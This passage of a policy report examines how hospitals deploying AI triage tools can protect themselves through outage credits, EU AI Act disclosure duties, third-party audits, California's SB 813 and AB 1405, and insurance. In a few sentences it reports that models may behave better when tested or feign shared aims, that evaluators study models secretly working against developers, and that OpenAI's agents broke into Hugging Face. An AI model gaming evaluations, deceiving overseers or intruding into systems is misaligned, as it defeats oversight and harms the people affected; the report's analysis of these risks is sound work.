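credit = multiplier × outage minutes × share of users affected × monthly fee ÷ scheduled minutes.

With a multiplier of 1 and everyone affected, the hospital group would get a credit of about $11,000 for a 20-day outage in a 30-day month. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2025) warned after an outage at Amazon's cloud service that customers with no other remedy may get a nominal credit for severe losses. Credits of $11,000 per customer would add only $1.1 million to the developer's costs, so it would still withdraw the model. With a multiplier of 9, each customer would get $100,000, but the developer would owe $10 million in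 credits and would do better to leave the model on. The developer could owe each customer at most just under $60,000, or 3% of the customer's loss, and still have a reason to withdraw the model.

In a pooled fund, five such developers contribute every year, and the fund pays half of each customer's loss after a safety withdrawal. If each developer has a 3% yearly chance of a withdrawal, the fund pays out an average of $15 million a year, or $3 million per member. A developer owes its contribution whether or not it withdraws a model, so the contribution doesn't affect its decision to withdraw one.

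| | Full carve-out | Fixed credits of $100,000 | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost of withdrawing | $4 million | $14 million | $4 million |
| Developer's average cost of leaving the model on | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer's cheaper choice | Withdraw | Leave on | Withdraw |
| Hospital group's loss if the model is withdrawn | $2 million | $1.9 million | $1 million |

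The carve-out can make developers too willing to withdraw models. If the possible disaster would cause only $5 billion in harm, the average harm from leaving the model on would be $100 million, half of what a withdrawal would cost the customers. A developer that still had to pay $500 million after a disaster would withdraw the model anyway. A developer might also describe an ordinary shortage of computing power as a safety problem to avoid paying for the outage.

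If the developer owes credits whatever the cause of an outage, it has no reason to mislabel the cause. It also has less reason to wait for the government to order a shutdown. Suppose that, if the developer leaves the model on, there is an even chance that the government will order the same shutdown later, too late to reduce the risk of disaster. Waiting then costs the developer $10 million plus half of $14 million, or $17 million, so withdrawing the model at once for $14 million is cheaper. If the contract excused ordered shutdowns from credits, waiting would cost only $12 million, and the developer would wait.

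The fund would help the hospital group most, but it would be the hardest to run. It would pay out about once every seven years, and each withdrawal would cost it $100 million, nearly seven years of contributions, so members would need to build up reserves or agree to pay more when needed. A flaw common to all five developers' models would cost $500 million at once. This is a realistic danger, since Anthropic found that competitors' models could do what had alarmed the government in June.

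Pooling also gives each developer less reason to test its models before release, because the other members pay four-fifths of its claims. The fund could make a developer pay the first few million dollars of a claim itself, but with these figures, requiring it to pay more than $6 million would again discourage withdrawals. Raising a member's contributions after a claim would have a similar effect.

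The hospital group also pays for the cover if the developer passes its contribution on to customers. Each customer then pays $30,000 a year, which equals the average value of a 3% chance of receiving $1 million, so a risk-neutral group gains nothing on average. A group that could not easily absorb a sudden $2 million loss might still want the cover, though an insurer might sell it similar business-interruption insurance.

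A good fallback may be a better investment. Suppose that regular drills and a tested second model cost the group $20,000 a year and would reduce its loss in a shutdown to $500,000. Without a fund, they save the group an average of $45,000 a year. They save it only $22,500 if the fund pays half of every loss, and nothing if the fund pays the whole loss. The fund could avoid this problem by paying only deployers that had tested their fallback within the past year. Dated drill records would be enough to prove this.

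## Information that developers owe to deployers

A hospital with a well-rehearsed fallback still has to know when to use it, and the developer has most of the facts that would help it decide. The hospital group's safety commitments depend on the same facts. The group can't keep the model away from unsuitable tasks unless it knows which uses the developer tested and which the developer ruled out. The group's own tests are hard to interpret without the developer's results for the original model, and they go out of date if the developer changes the model without notice. News of an accident at another hospital may be the only warning of a rare defect.

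Such facts can be worth more than a promise to pay. Suppose the group has a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million accident even with nurse review, and notes in two languages account for 60% of that risk. If the developer disclosed this weakness, the group could send those patients straight to a nurse and cut the risk to 0.4%. That would save an average of $30,000 a year, before paying for the extra nursing time. The developer's promise to pay up to $200,000 after an accident was worth only $1,600 a year.

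### Downstream providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out in some detail what companies in the AI supply chain must tell one another, but it uses "deployer" more narrowly than usual. Under the Act, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, while a company that builds a model into a system is a downstream provider. One organisation can be both. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, gives the example of a bank that builds a recruitment system for its own human resources department.

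A hospital group in the EU that built its own triage assistant would also have both roles, but a clinic that bought the finished assistant from a start-up would be only a deployer. The model's developer would owe documentation to the hospital group and the start-up, but not to the clinic.

The clinic has to rely on the start-up for information about the system. The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. The provider of such a system must give deployers instructions for use that state how accurate it is. The start-up can pass on only what the developer has told it or what it has measured.

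### What the Act requires, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give downstream providers enough information for a "good understanding" of what a model can and cannot do, and to keep that information up to date. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its size and architecture, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

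The list does not include test results, incidents or a deadline for announcing changes. A hospital could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without test results, but the developer could reply that the law protects its trade secrets. If regulators ask, a developer must give them its evaluation results and a description of how it trained and tested the model. Punzi and colleagues point out that downstream providers get only part of the documentation that regulators can get, although they are the ones who must prove that a high-risk system complies.

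The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, adds some detail. Its signatories complete a standard form for each model and agree to answer downstream providers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. The promise to answer requests may be the Code's most useful one for a hospital. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code does not close the main gap, because the form largely follows the Act's division between what regulators see and what customers see. According to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act.

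As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 25* goes further, but only for high-risk systems. If a customer changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then give the customer adequate technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. For example, a hospital would need this information and access if it adapted a general office assistant for triage.

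However, the supplier has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms might be enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines on when a general-purpose system counts as high-risk. Under the draft, a disclaimer does not help a supplier whose other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to the duty to cooperate. Anthropic allows triage, so it would probably find it harder to rely on the exception than OpenAI, whose terms disclaim diagnosis and treatment.

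A hospital that rents a model and builds its own system would rely on a different part of Article 25. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Act leaves the contents of the agreement to the parties. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) sees some value in this flexibility but warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may refuse to supply high-risk systems at all, which would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine.

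It may also be unclear who should sign if the hospital's contract is with a cloud service and not with the model's developer. If an AI agent calls on a search engine while running, the search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Developers that release a model under an open-source licence generally don't owe downstream providers the Article 53 documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. But open-source suppliers' exemption from written agreements does not cover general-purpose models, so in theory a developer might need an agreement with every hospital that downloads its model for triage.

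The Act allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it had not yet done so.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July, introduced fines for breaching these Article 25 duties but also postponed the duties. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and none of the money would go to the hospital.

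| Duty | Who benefits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Downstream providers | In force, but models on the market by August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
| Code of Practice | Downstream providers and regulators | Voluntary |
| Cooperation after a change of purpose (Article 25) | The company that made the system high-risk | Postponed |
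| Written agreement with suppliers (Article 25) | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed |
| Instructions for use of high-risk systems | Deployers | Postponed |

The postponed duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The first date should apply to triage, but the second may apply instead if the assistant is also a medical device. Systems already in service by the applicable date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a private hospital that launches its assistant now may still have no right to a written agreement in 2028.

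Article 53 is currently the only one of these information duties that binds developers. The AI Office has so far enforced the rules for general-purpose models mainly through talks with companies, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A hospital that wants more than the minimum documentation has to get it by contract.

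### Model clauses for buyers

A group of public procurement specialists has drafted model clauses for buying AI, with the Commission's support. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version requires the supplier to provide technical documentation and instructions for use, make sure the system keeps logs, and correct the system if it stops meeting the requirements. The supplier must also cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. If a patient's family asked why the assistant ranked the patient as non-urgent, the hospital would have a contractual right to the supplier's help in answering.

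Standard terms give a buyer much less. Even OpenAI's documentation warranty leaves the company largely free to decide what to document.

The clauses are optional, and a buyer can attach them to an existing contract, as JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* explains. They don't cover liability, so a buyer whose supplier breaks them may have to claim under the main contract, subject to its liability cap. They work best for a large buyer whose supplier built the whole system. A start-up that signs them with a clinic promises to provide information that it may have to get from a developer that hasn't agreed to supply it.

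### Whether information survives the chain

The largest recent study of this question, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), concerns licences. It traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. The datasets and models came from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and the applications from GitHub, a code-hosting site. In 91,067 chains, or 39%, a dataset or model with no known licence led to a product with a definite one. One popular language model has a permissive licence and is used in 1,656 applications, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence.

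Limits on use are more relevant to safety. Some licences written for AI models forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. Applications built on models with these licences kept the same type of licence only 4.2% of the time. Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. A clinic could therefore buy a triage tool without learning that the underlying model's licence forbids medical use.

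The study compares license labels rather than full legal texts. A permissive label on an application may cover only the application's own code, so it doesn't prove that the developer ignored the model's terms. The sample is also unusual because Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models that declare their training data. They cite an earlier finding that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do so. Nobody knows whether the other models are better or worse. Chains of paid contracts may preserve information better than free downloads do, because each buyer has a supplier to ask.

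Punzi and colleagues studied documentation from the perspective of a company that depends on it. They turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a long list of questions and suggested evidence for answering each one. One question is how a recruitment system calculates a candidate's score. A company using an open model could examine the scoring method directly. With a closed model, the suggested evidence is the developer's model card (a short public description of the model) and the company's reasons for choosing its performance measures. The study shows which evidence is hard to get, but it doesn't measure how good developers' documents are.

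### A usable information guarantee

A developer could promise a deployer the missing information in four clauses. The deadlines below are only suggestions.

| Promise | What the contract would require | How the hospital could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Named documents | Tested and excluded uses, known failures, and results of agreed tests for each version, before signing and after every update | A document is missing or out of date |
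| Notice of material change | 30 days' notice of planned changes to the model, its filters or its built-in instructions, and same-day notice of urgent safety changes | Repeated test cases give different results |
| Notice of incidents | A warning within 72 hours of confirming a serious failure in a similar use | Another customer or a regulator reports the failure first |
| True statements | A fixed payment, and the right to leave with a refund, if the developer knowingly misstates or leaves out a failure | Test records that come to light in a dispute |

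The second clause defines a material change by what the developer alters, such as a filter, because the developer may not know how the change affects triage.

Speed matters most for incidents. Suppose a defect causes ten accidents a year among a developer's 1,000 deployers. If the developer warns everyone a week after the first accident, an average of 0.2 more will happen before the warning. If it takes six months, about five more will. The hospital will also have its own deadlines. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died, and the provider may need the developer's help to find the cause.

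The developer can pass on only the information it receives. When customers keep their own logs, as Anthropic's new safeguards will allow, the developer depends more on their reports. A hospital may hesitate to report a mistake that a patient's lawyer could later use against it. The contract could let the developer share the model version, the circumstances and any precautions, but not the hospital's name. That would protect the hospital from publicity, though a court might still order the developer to hand over the original report.

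The penalty for false statements doesn't have to be very large. Suppose a developer has 100 hospital customers and knows about the problem with notes in two languages. Disclosing it would cost the developer $1 million in lost sales, and customers would have a one-in-four chance of finding out if it kept quiet. The developer would profit from concealing the problem unless it had to pay customers at least $4 million if they found out, or $40,000 per hospital. That amount per hospital is a fifth of a year's fees, well within the usual liability cap.

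A penalty that applies only to known failures gives a developer a reason not to look for them, so the first clause should name the tests the developer must run, including some on data like the hospital's. The hospital would also have to prove what the developer knew, so the contract should require the developer to keep dated test records and let a neutral expert inspect them in a dispute.

### Developers' objections

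Developers most often object that documentation would reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a much weaker one for withholding error rates. A hospital can learn that a model loses details in long bilingual notes without knowing how the developer trained it. If a document contains both kinds of information, the developer could remove the sensitive parts or let a few named hospital employees read it under a confidentiality agreement.

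The security objection is stronger. A list of ways to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers, and one of the developer's customers may be an attacker. But an accidental failure, such as classifying a heart attack as indigestion, gives attackers little to exploit, and the developer can tell every affected customer about it. For a jailbreak, the developer could tell customers how serious the problem is and what precautions to take, and withhold the method until it has a fix. Some failures fall between these cases. If certain wording in a note makes the assistant rank a patient as urgent, nurses need to know, but patients who learned the trick could jump the queue.

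Developers can also object that they can't foresee every failure, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept this for AI agents. A developer should therefore promise to disclose what it has tested and learned, without claiming that the list of failures is complete. It could also give the hospital a test account and test cases, so the hospital can look for failures in its own combination of model, training notes and record system.

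Confidential access helps a deployer only if it can understand the documents. The hospital group may employ someone who can, but a small clinic probably doesn't, so it may do better to rely on an outside auditor that has seen the full documents.

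## Audits and certificates from third parties

An auditor can read a developer's confidential test records once, on behalf of a thousand clinics, and publish a conclusion that all of them can understand. This costs much less than if every clinic hired its own expert, and it keeps the developer's trade secrets from customers. But the clinics then have to trust the auditor, whom the developer usually pays.

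### From the standard to revocation

Suppose the start-up that sells the triage assistant to clinics wants a certificate for it. The process begins with a standard, a written list of what the product or its maker must do. A strict standard might allow the assistant to rank no more than 2% of urgent patients too low, while a looser one might require only a procedure for monitoring such errors. A clinic can rely on a certificate only for what the standard requires. If the standard is weak, the clinic has no claim against an auditor who applied it correctly.

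Next, the auditor tests the product, perhaps by inspecting documents, interviewing staff and running the assistant on sample cases. The results hold for the version, settings and kinds of patients in the test. If the auditor tests carelessly, the start-up can sue for breach of contract, but the clinic can't because it has no contract with the auditor.

The auditor then writes a report, which normally goes to the start-up. The clinic may see only the certificate, although the report's list of exclusions could matter more to the clinic. For example, if the auditor tested only notes written in English, the audit provides no evidence about notes in two languages.

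If the clinic relies on the certificate and a patient dies, whether it can sue the auditor depends on the state. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had relied on an audit of a computer company's accounts. The California Supreme Court held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor meant the report to influence them, and for fraud if their reliance was foreseeable. California courts would probably start from the same rule for AI auditors. A clinic could improve its position by asking for a reliance letter, in which the auditor agrees that the clinic may rely on the report. The auditor might charge for this and cap its liability.

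Injured people have sometimes had more success suing certifiers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a shopper who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. The shopper had seen the seal and trusted it, but a patient has probably never heard of the certificate on a clinic's triage software.

Finally, an auditor who learns of a serious failure can revoke the certificate, but may not know which clinics use the product. The clinic's contract should therefore require the start-up to report any suspension or revocation to the clinic the same day, and let the clinic cancel with a refund. If the clinic keeps using the assistant after it hears of a revocation, a patient's lawyer will have good evidence of negligence.

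### ISO 42001 and AIUC-1

The two best-known certificates for AI companies are ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to handle AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance, launched it in 2025.

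| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 (2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Risk assessments, policies, records and staff practice | Company controls, plus attempts to make the agent fail |
| How often | Full audit every three years, with a smaller one at least once a year | Yearly certificate, with technical tests at least every quarter |
| Who does it | A certification body that a national accreditation body has approved | An audit firm that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has approved |
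| What a hospital can infer | The company has a working process for managing AI risks | The agent resisted a set of general attacks and errors at the last test |

Anthropic has held an ISO 42001 certificate since January 2025. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a certified company could sell a triage assistant that misranks one urgent patient in ten if it had assessed and accepted that risk under its own procedures.

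AIUC-1 is closer to what the hospital group needs, because testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or produce harmful output. But a general test will not measure how the assistant ranks heart attacks. The company that writes the standard also approves the auditors and earns money from the insurance. An insurer that pays claims on certified products wants accurate tests, but it also wants more customers.

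### Whether paid auditors tell the truth

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where many factories must have their pollution audited every year. The factories choose and pay the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state regulator in 473 plants. For about half of them, picked at random, they changed the system in several ways:

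- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- technicians measured pollution again at a random sample of plants;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants accounting for most of the reduction. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the false reports were probably caused by the old system's incentives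 rather than a shortage of honest firms. The researchers changed several things together, so they could not tell which change mattered most.

False reports on this scale would make a certificate almost useless. Suppose half the triage assistants on the market meet the 2% limit and half have a 4% error rate. An honest auditor who uses the earlier test on 1,000 urgent cases will pass about 97% of the good ones and 3% of the bad ones, so a certified assistant has a 97% chance of being good. In Gujarat, auditors passed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. If AI auditors did the same, a certified assistant would have only a 52% chance of being good, compared with 50% for one picked at random.

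A lax certificate can even be a bad sign. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites that carried privacy seals with a cross-section of about half a million popular sites. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and malicious downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 2.5% of all the sites it tested as untrustworthy, but 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the leading issuer. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's conditions were loose enough for them to get one. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau's stricter programme were slightly more trustworthy than average.

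TRUSTe was also lax about renewals. In 2014 it paid $200,000 to settle a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped promised yearly reviews in more than 1,000 cases.

AI developers create the same incentives when they choose and pay their own auditors. An AI model is easier to check than a factory's emissions in one respect, because a second tester can run the same cases on the same version of the model, while emissions change from day to day. But many safety claims, unlike pollution limits, have no agreed measure. A model may also behave better when it is being tested. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic wants evaluators with enough expertise to notice when a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims.

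### How California's SB 813 lost its legal protection

California has the first US law that sets up independent verification organizations (IVOs). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the law's first draft, from March 2025, in which the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Deployers, and anyone else sued for an injury or property damage caused by a certified product, would have had a defence except in cases of intentional misconduct.

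The committee's staff thought this would make companies less careful. In their example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't sue the company or the developer. Deployers would be better off not looking for dangers at all, since ignorance would help them show that any harm was unintentional. Certifiers competing for customers would also be tempted to lower their standards.

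The hospital example supports the first objection. If the $5 million loss consisted entirely of legal claims, a certificate would have reduced it to almost nothing. The nurse reviews would have cost the hospital group $60,000 a year without saving it any money.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit | Who was protected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defence against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Developers, deployers and users |
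| After the April 2025 hearing | Presumption of due care, which contrary evidence could overturn | Developers only |
| Enacted in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Nobody automatically |

Jerry McNerney, the senator behind the bill, accepted the April change in response to these concerns. The change left hospitals without protection, because the new presumption covered only developers. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers later deleted the presumption too, in the same revision that moved the scheme from the attorney general to a new commission.

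The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' January analysis, *SB 813* (2026), gives no reason for this second change. Opposition is the most likely explanation. A group representing consumers' lawyers had argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account without a special rule, and child-safety and technology-policy groups had asked for the shield's removal. The Senate's appropriations committee worried that the presumption could make trials longer and more expensive. Even after the presumption was removed, the consumers' lawyers were still listed as opponents in January, and TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

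The final wording about lawsuits came from amendments in July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This wording applies to anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI, so a hospital could show a jury a favourable audit, and a patient's lawyer could point to a fault that the audit found and the hospital ignored.

### What the two California laws require

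Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes the scheme voluntary, so no company has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But a company that dislikes an honest report can still choose another IVO the next year, much as Gujarat's factories could.

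The audits may also fail to measure how often the assistant ranks patients too low, which is what a hospital most wants to know. A covered audit had been defined as an assessment of whether an AI system met the minimum safety and reliability requirements of state law. Late in the process, lawmakers changed this to an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with that law, so an auditor could approve the start-up's controls without measuring the assistant's error rate.

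AB 1405 has more provisions on the quality of reports. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may do covered audits. Each report must give the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. Where appropriate, it must also suggest fixes for the faults the auditor finds. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

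Auditors may not audit their own work, and an employee who was materially responsible for a company's system cannot help audit it within 12 months of leaving. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

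The report goes to the audited company, and the law gives that company's customers no right to see it. An auditor that breaks the rules may lose its registration, and the state may refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not give deployers a right to sue, so a clinic would have to depend on the general rules about misrepresentation or on a reliance letter.

For now, the main benefit is probably that buyers will be able to compare auditors more easily. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

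### Audit duties for large developers

Until 2026, California lawmakers had repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills before passing them. Business groups argued that there were hardly any qualified AI auditors and no common auditing standards. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which includes an audit requirement, and the governor signalled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly committee, the act requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year.

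The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. The report must describe any important deviations, the audit methods and any conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a high-level summary. Because the act concerns catastrophic risks, a hospital would learn something about how disciplined the developer is, but little about how well its model handles triage.

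Other schemes are less advanced. Ohio has considered its own IVO bill, Connecticut a pilot programme and Virginia a study. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft released in June 2026 would require large developers to be verified twice a year by a federally licensed IVO. The licensing body could suspend bad IVOs and refer problems to the attorney general.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to independent checks of their safety controls. Reuters reported on December 3 that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for those controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work without knowing exactly what to check. A hospital that uses these companies' models cannot enforce the commitments,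 because they were made to the White House.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six have company computers, office space and internal tools. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what it covers.

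Most evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and METR was the only organisation at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report on those terms. Buyers who read that an outside expert reviewed a model should therefore ask whether the developer could have blocked publication of the review.

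OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, six people will work within OpenAI for four months under Apollo's agreement and publish two reports, mainly about whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice.

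OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Critics noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which staff they talk to. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat, where employees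 might mention problems that never reach a formal document. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Even deep access is of limited use if evaluators have too little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated on site for six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

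Outside review has still produced findings that a developer might not have volunteered. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and wrote that the report's evidence alone would probably not have convinced it that the risk from automated AI research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR may find it easier than a commercial auditor would to disagree with a developer, since it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

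These evaluators study dangers such as loss of control, and none has promised to test how well models triage patients. Hospitals care about such dangers mainly because they could cause a model to be withdrawn suddenly.

### Designing an audit that deployers can rely on

A hospital group negotiating for an audit should first try to keep the developer from choosing the auditor. A hospital association could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one at random for each product. If an audit costs $200,000 and 1,000 clinics use the product, adding a levy of $200 a year to each clinic's fee would pay for it. A levy is more reliable than voluntary contributions, because clinics could read the results without contributing. Anthropic's policy proposals in June 2026 included pooled or government funding for evaluators, so some developers may not resist the idea.

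Random assignment of auditors reduces their incentive to please a client, and spot checks deal with auditors who are careless or corrupt. Suppose an auditor can gain $50,000 by passing a bad product and would lose $500,000 in future business if caught. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. If a spot check detects only half of all false reports, the association would have to check more than one audit in five. It should choose which audits to check after the reports are submitted, so that auditors can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

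The contract should also define the audit's scope. For the triage desk, it could specify the limits on ranking patients too low or too high, the kinds of notes in the sample and the standing instructions in use. An ISO 42001 certificate could add evidence that the start-up handles complaints and changes in an orderly way. The hospital group should get a reliance letter and the full report, except for genuine secrets.

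When a certificate expires needs as much attention as the first test. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have required certifiers to specify which updates required a new certificate, but the enacted law has no such rule. If a developer updates its model every month and an auditor tests it every quarter, the version in use will be untested about two-thirds of the time. A certificate could name one version and lapse when the developer replaces it, unless the new version first passes a shorter test on fresh cases. For an urgent safety fix, the contract could allow a grace period of perhaps two weeks, with nurses reviewing every ranking until the test results arrive.

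## Insurance for deployers

Certification alone doesn't provide compensation when a certified assistant misses a heart attack. Insurers can pay such claims because they collect premiums from many customers in advance and regulators make them hold reserves. In the hospital group's decision rule, insurance raises q, the chance of getting the money, and allows K to be much larger than a year's fees. But the group has to pay for the cover unless it can persuade the developer to contribute.

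### From application to claim

The group first fills in an application that describes the assistant, the model behind it, the number of patients and the nurse reviews. If the insurer later finds a serious misstatement in the application, it may cancel the policy and refuse the claim. The insurer may also inspect the system. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the German company, which has insured AI models since 2018, looks for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data. The company then uses past performance data to estimate how often the model will fall short, and the premium depends on the model's quality and stability.

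Suppose an insurer covers the $5 million accident with a $1 million deductible, the part of each loss that the group pays itself. The insurer expects to pay out an average of $40,000 a year if nurses review every ranking and $80,000 if they don't. If it adds 25% for costs and profit, it will charge $50,000 a year with the reviews or $100,000 without them. The reviews then save the group $50,000 a year in premiums and an average of $10,000 in deductibles, and the $60,000 total equals their cost. Without insurance, they saved an average of only $50,000.

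This works only if the insurer can tell whether the reviews happen. If it charges everyone the same premium, the reviews save the group just $10,000 a year, and the group will skip them.

A risk-neutral group would still not buy this policy, because it pays an average of $120,000 a year with insurance and reviews, compared with $100,000 without either. A developer that wanted the reviews could contribute $20,000 towards the premium. The developer could also get the reviews by offering a $10,000 rebate without insurance, so the larger contribution makes sense only if the group is worried about a sudden $5 million loss.

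The policy's conditions might require the group to continue the reviews and report accidents promptly. After an accident, the insurer checks that the group met the conditions, then pays the loss above the deductible, up to the policy's limit. Some AI policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If a family sues two years after an accident and the hospital has dropped its policy by then, the hospital has no cover, even if it was paying premiums when the accident happened.

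### Lawsuits and missed targets

Liability insurance pays when somebody makes a legal claim against the deployer, while a performance guarantee pays when the model exceeds an agreed error rate, even if nobody sues or is harmed.

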